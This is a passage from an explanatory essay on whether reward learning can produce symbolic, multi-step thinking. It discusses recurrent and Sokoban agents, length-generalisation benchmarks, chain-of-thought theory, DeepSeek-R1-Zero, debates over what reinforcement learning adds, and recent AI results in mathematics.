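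The apparent randomness came from the step between the second and third curves, which stretched the second curve and folded it in half. In a simplified version of this fold, let x be the position along the curve, from 0 to 1. Each round doubles x if it is below 0.5 and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2x, and the output is 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0.30, the positions are 0.60, 0.80, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.80, which give 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Starting from 0.31, they are 0.62, 0.76, 0.48, 0.96, 0.08 and 0.16, which give 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The two strings match for five rounds and differ in the sixth, but both always follow the rule for the other two symbols.

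This network has much of what Shibata wants. It runs by itself, follows a rule and still does something unpredictable. But its activity settled at first and became chaotic only as it learned, so it does not support his view that a network should start from chaos. Only about half of the training runs succeeded. The three regions are discrete, and the network reuses them in every round, but each one always has the same role.

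Tani's group later turned to reinforcement learning. *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019) used a task based on an earlier one from Shibata's group. A two-wheeled robot started from random positions and had to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order. It got a reward for each target it reached in the correct order. The robot could sense the targets and the reward it had just received, but nothing indicated which target came next.

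The network had 100 fast units and 50 slow ones. Each unit updated its state u by

u(new) = (1 − 1/τ) × u(old) + (1/τ) × (signals from other units and sensors).

A fast unit (τ = 2) replaces half of its state at each step, and a slow unit (τ = 8) replaces an eighth. If no signals arrived for eight steps, a fast unit would keep 0.4% of its original state and a slow one 34%. Only the fast units received the sensor signals and controlled the wheels.

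After training, the robot succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the two groups of units had developed different functions. The slow units' activity followed much the same pattern in every episode, even though the target positions and wheel movements differed. The average similarity between episodes, where 1 means identical, was 0.95 for the slow units and 0.81 for the fast units.

The researchers then tested whether the slow states controlled the robot's behaviour. In one trained agent, they calculated the average slow state halfway along the route to each target. When they held the slow units at one of these averages, the robot kept heading for the corresponding target wherever it was. When they held the fast units fixed instead, the robot only made a constant movement. The slow state therefore worked like a label for a goal, and the fast units generated the movements to reach it.

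Han and colleagues then changed the order to green, blue, red and later to blue, green, red. The agent learned each new order in far fewer episodes than the first. An LSTM of similar size learned the first order well but had more trouble with the later ones. In another run, the researchers froze all the weights of the fast level before the last change, and the agent still learned the new order, evidently by reusing its skills for reaching targets.

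These states are the closest thing to symbols in the reward-trained agents described so far, and they formed without a separate store for each item. But the designers supplied the two speeds, and performance dropped sharply when they swapped them. It is also less clear that the agent reused the labels. Han and colleagues did not compare slow states across orders, because they thought the states might change drastically as the agent adapted. The agent also needed further training for every new order, whereas a system with a rule for "go to the first item, then the second" could follow a new order at once. A direct test would be to tell the agent the required order at the start of each episode, train it on four of the six possible orders, and try the other two without further training.

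### Longer strings

A network that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to larger problems than it met in training. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. All of them learned from the correct output and not from reward. The table gives the accuracy of the best run on five of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%:

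| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Recurrent with a stack | Recurrent with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a string twice | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 58.5% |

The pattern follows the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. Parity needs only a fixed number of states, however long the string is. A network has to store a whole string to reverse it, which for 40 bits means distinguishing about a trillion possible strings. A stack makes this easy because it returns items in reverse order. Writing a string twice in the same order needs a memory that the network can read from the beginning, such as a tape.

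A plain network's failure to reverse long strings is therefore poor evidence that it cannot learn rules, because it may lack the memory to store the string. On parity, where storage is not a problem, it learned a rule that still worked on strings more than ten times as long as any in its training. This is a real but modest success for learning without built-in structure, since the rule involves only two states and two inputs.

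Memory did not guarantee success either. The tape network failed at multiplication, which takes more steps than it could perform. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten runs, so the scores indicate what a design could learn rather than what it usually learned. They caution that another training method might find solutions that theirs missed.

They also looked at how the networks used their memory. On arithmetic with brackets, the network with a stack stored its running result when a bracket opened, worked through the contents, and retrieved the result when the bracket closed. Nobody had programmed this procedure, although the designers had provided the stack and trained the network with the correct answers. The network stored whatever number it had reached in the same kind of place and later treated it in the same way, which is close to using a variable.

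### Bigger boards

The Sokoban agent, which learned from reward, allows a similar test. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Its kernels do the same thing at every square, so they can process a board of any size, but the last part of the network, which turns the hidden state into a move, accepts only 10 by 10. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part in 2024. They used probes to read a suggested next move at every square, then combined the suggestions into one decision. They fitted this combination to the original network's choices on 3,000 levels, and it matched the network's choices about 78% of the time on new levels of medium difficulty.

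With the new output, the agent solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It solved only 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than its training boards, so size was not the only source of difficulty. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training boards.

The researchers also built simple zigzag levels, which require little more than following a long corridor. The agent solved these up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much time it had to think. The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains that the agent failed because the values that represent a path fade a little with every square, and training had made the kernels strong enough only for short paths. If 90% of a value survived each square, for example, 35% would be left after 10 squares but only 1.5% after 40.

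They therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. In the example above, each square would then multiply the value by 1.08, so it would no longer fade. With this change, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level with a misleading branch, where it had previously failed at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the agent failing on the 40-by-40 level at 1.4. At 1.4, its plan got stuck in a loop, and the values on other squares changed rapidly and erratically.

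The agent had thus learned a more general way of extending and pruning paths than its behaviour suggested, and changing one number was enough to reveal this. But people had to find that number, and a stronger change of the same kind destroyed the plan. Even at the better setting, the plan faded again on much larger boards. The erratic values at 1.4 also resemble what happens when g increases in the networks that Matsuki and colleagues studied. In this agent, such dynamics made it impossible to back out of a bad path, the opposite of the benefit that Shibata expects from chaos.

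### Whether a planned push is a symbol

The path channels partly meet the definition of a symbol. The network applies the same rule to "push right" at every square, and its final choice at each square is nearly all-or-nothing because competing directions suppress each other.

However, the shared kernels give the agent the same kind of help that Marcus's network gets from handling a whole number with a single connection, which lets it copy any number. The kernels treat all squares alike, so the agent did not have to learn to do so and only had to learn what to put in each square.

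A plain recurrent network gets no such help but can still solve most levels. Researchers could train one on levels whose solutions often push boxes to the right, but never in one particular corner of the board, and then test it on levels that require a right push there. A DRC should pass almost automatically. If a plain network also passed, it would have learned to treat "push right" as the same move even in a corner where it had never used it.

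## Does reasoning in language models answer the question?

Language models trained with reward have learned to work through long problems before they answer, and they do so in words, which are discrete and reusable. If written reasoning counts as a sequence of internal states, the thinking that Shibata could not find in 2017 may since have appeared in language models, which he was not studying.

### Recurrence through text

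A language model produces one token at a time. Its transformer uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs again. The process as a whole is therefore recurrent, although the transformer has no recurrent connections. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state".

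This loop matters because information inside a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of computation in a row before it picks a token. Only that token carries the result back to the first layer, where another 60 layers can build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do in series, and that T written steps raise the limit to T. In its experiments on three tasks thought to be inherently serial, transformers without written steps either needed many layers or failed.

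Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the model has to work out their order after a long list of swaps. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order, can do this. A language model can imitate the machine by writing down its state after every swap:

| Next swap in the list | Token the model writes |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Positions 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| Positions 1 and 5 | ECADB |

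To write each row, the model needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap, which it retrieves from its input by attention. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine this way, writing one token per input symbol and one more for the final answer. Unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no transformer of fixed depth can simulate all such machines on inputs of every length without writing the steps. The same limit applies to the five cups, because tracking them is as hard as simulating any finite-state machine.

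Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to Turing machines. Each token records what changed in one step: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the model looks up the machine's last step at that position. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network had to encode the whole tape in fractions of unlimited precision. Here, because the text stores the tape, the precision of the network's numbers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

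The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that with no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. These proofs use slightly idealised transformers and show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, not that training would find them.

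Picking a token also combines convergence with transition, as Shibata and Goto wanted. Small disturbances in the hidden state usually disappear because the model still picks the same token, and that token then changes the input for the next step. However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning avoids this limit, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can match written reasoning in the same number of steps.

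Designers built all of this discreteness into the model by giving it a fixed vocabulary and making it pick one item at a time. This is the kind of structure that the fourth view calls for.

### What reward did to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration that reward can train such chains comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and trained it by reward, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions.

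The model was prompted to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. A program checked the answers by comparing them with a known result or by running tests on code. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

The learning algorithm was GRPO, as in the Ouro experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper with detailed appendices, reports that each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and that training ran for 10,400 steps.

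On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, until it was using hundreds to thousands of tokens on a problem. The reward did not depend on length, so the model could think for longer without penalty, up to a fixed limit.

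The model also began to correct itself. In one example, while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it squared both sides twice, then wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. The published extract stops before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the correction succeeded.

DeepSeek's researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These figures need some caution because longer responses contain more of every word, and the researchers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped. A word like "wait" also suggests self-correction but doesn't prove it. The rise in accuracy is much stronger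 evidence that the longer reasoning was useful.

The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a poorer test because its developers first trained it on thousands of examples that people had helped to rewrite in a conversational style. They warn that its vivid reasoning style mainly reflects their design choices.

### Did reward create the reasoning or draw it out?

Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3 Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this data included many written examples of reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers credit this exposure with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which the reward could then select among.

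This head start matters because GRPO needs at least one right answer in each group. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 answers right about 93% of the time, but a model with a one in 10,000 chance will do so only 0.16% of the time.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested what else a model needs at the start. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reward training. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

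The researchers used another language model to detect four habits in the two models' reasoning: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. To find out whether this caused the difference, they briefly trained Llama to imitate examples containing the habits and then repeated the reward training. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

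Two controls make this result convincing. Llama did not benefit from examples in which the reasoning was empty or consisted of filler tokens, and stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as examples with right answers. The model had to start with a way of searching, and could then learn from reward to find right answers.

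When Llama had learned all four habits, training with reward strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by further training Llama on ordinary mathematical web text, selected for passages that show the habits. This suggests that Qwen got its advantage from human text, though they did not examine Qwen's training data. The experiment covers one game and two small models, and does not show whether Llama would have developed the habits on its own with much longer training.

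### What the untrained model could already do

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend the stronger claim that the reward training methods of the time add no new ability. They compared models before and after reward training by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. (They are not the Yue and colleagues who mixed hidden information into words.)

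An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the untrained model does better, because it occasionally solves problem B and the trained model never does.

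Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, but pass@256 on the same problems fell. Making the trained model's output more random narrowed the gap but did not close it.

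Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained models' successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, the untrained model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers also estimated that the trained model's solutions were among the untrained model's more likely outputs. They tested this on only two problems, so it is weak evidence that all the trained model's reasoning was already present in the untrained model.

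In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add new patterns of reasoning but existing reward methods do not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself undergone extensive reward training, so the comparison does not establish where its reasoning patterns came from.

### Longer training and harder problems

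One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used reward to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the study doesn't show that reward can start a skill, only that it can extend one.

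*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests this could happen because reward improves the simple steps a model can already do, which then lets it complete long solutions that were absent before. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, which is effectively never. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed in about 12% of attempts.

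Reward training only works if the model can get some reward along the way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from ordinary reward training on problems just beyond its reach. It argues that training needs some outside structure before reward becomes informative, and that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Zaremba and Sutskever likewise found in 2015 that their controller needed to train on short sequences before long ones.

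The evidence from 2026 thus favours a middle position. Training with rewards can produce solutions that a base model would practically never reach, but it builds them from steps the model can already take. The difference between creating an ability and drawing out an existing one is also smaller than the two sides of the dispute suggest. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and cannot tell which attempt was right, does not have the ability in any ordinary sense, so making it succeed reliably is a real achievement.

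Shibata cannot consistently dismiss it, because reward has the same role in his own hypothesis. A language model's early exploration consists of attempts that resemble human writing, which succeed far more often than a chaotic network's irregular activity would.

### The case that thinking has emerged

One could cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero as evidence that multi-step symbolic thinking has now emerged under reward. It passes through thousands of discrete states without new input, and what it writes next depends on the problem. No one showed it which steps to take. During training, its reasoning became longer and more accurate even though the reward did not depend on the content of that reasoning.

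It also comes close to the definition of thinking that Hanna and Corrado propose, since writing a line of reasoning neither changes the problem nor itself earns credit for correctness. The prompt and the reward for using tags required a reasoning section, so the model did not choose whether to think, but it did learn how long to reason and when to backtrack.

By Shibata's standard, the model's transitions are rational in a measurable sense and need no external trigger once the model has read the problem. The problem stays available throughout, as the board does for the Sokoban agent. Unlike the board, the text also preserves every intermediate result, so the model can build on a result thousands of tokens later.

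A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the model's answer changes. It also has a second model try to infer the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the answers depend on the reasoning or that the reasoning supports them. If the answer hardly depends on the text, the text probably shouldn't count as thinking, even if it looks sensible. This objection is weaker for problems that are too long for the network to solve within its layers, because the model needs the text to solve them.

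### The case that the question still stands

People who take the opposing view accept all these results but deny that they answer Shibata's question. He asked what an agent can develop from reward without anyone designing it in. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a vocabulary that people had designed, and it had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text containing arithmetic, algebra and patterns of argument. Even "wait" appeared many times in that text, where people were correcting themselves. Through reward, the model learned when to use such moves and how to chain them, but it did not have to invent them.

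It could not have done so in this setting, because a transformer with random weights would produce random tokens and would almost never write even the tags in the right places. It would get no reward and learn nothing. The result fits Hanna and Corrado's view well, because pretraining on text supplied a large stock of skills that thoughts could invoke.

No person invents language or algebra alone, and people learn most of their symbols from others. It would be odd to deny that a child thinks because its words came from its parents, which is a good reason to call what language models do thinking. But this doesn't make the models evidence about learning from reward alone, just as a child's education isn't evidence about how language began.

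The second verdict therefore better answers the original question. The first is right about a different question, because a single reward at the end can train useful chains of thousands of steps in a network that already has symbols and some rough habits of reasoning. But no network that began with random weights and learned from reward alone has been shown to develop such symbols.

### Whether text-trained models can find anything new

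In a February 2025 paper, Shibata gives another reason for doubting language models. He argues that inspiration requires lateral thinking, which departs from established common sense. He holds that neither interpolating nor extrapolating from existing data can produce such thinking, and that current generative methods would have difficulty overcoming this limit. He cites a study in which machine-written text shared more passages with the web than high-quality human writing did. He also mentions that ChatGPT and Gemini, when asked, deny that they think as people do. This is weak evidence, because a model's training shapes its answer to that question.

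Most of the studies he cites date from 2023 and 2024. Open problems in mathematics have since provided a much harder test. They have no known solution to copy, and mathematicians or a computer can check a proposed solution.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that, as n increases, the largest possible count grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than any fixed power of n above 1, such as n^1.01. The solution could not have been in the model's training text, because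 nobody had found one in 80 years.

At least one such result probably didn't come from trying huge numbers of cases. The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its table of derivatives is a nonzero constant. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

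Counterexamples are also a minority of the AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One of the AI proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

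Some results are better evidence of novelty than others. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September is one of the most famous, but *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports a dispute over its origin. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. This dispute does not affect the unit distance result.

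If Shibata means that a model trained on text cannot go beyond existing knowledge, these results refute his claim. He could instead make the weaker claim that the models only recombine known techniques in new ways. But much of the best human mathematics also does that, and without a test that separates recombination from inspiration, no discovery could count against the weaker claim.

The results also weaken his objection that a single temperature setting controls all of a language model's randomness. The temperature only rescales the probabilities that the network computes from the preceding text. At the same setting, a model can give one token a probability of 99% in the middle of a calculation and spread the probability over dozens of tokens when it selects an approach. Training by reward can change both distributions. The models of 2026 found new mathematics although nobody had built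 chaotic dynamics into them, so a designer does not need to start from chaos to get novelty.

### What this leaves open about hidden states

The mathematical results reveal little about thinking in hidden states, because a finished proof does not show which steps a model wrote out and which took place inside the network. Between two tokens, an ordinary transformer can carry out no more hidden steps in sequence than it has layers, so any longer chain has to pass through text. The leading models have also learned from both human writing and reward, and a proof does not show what each contributed.

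Some reasoning seems to move out of the text during training. At first, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown wrote out its checks, such as that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later in training, it stopped evaluating its attempts in words and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. It must still have detected when it reached the target, presumably within its layers. But each hidden check was short, and the text still contained the list of failed attempts that kept the search going.
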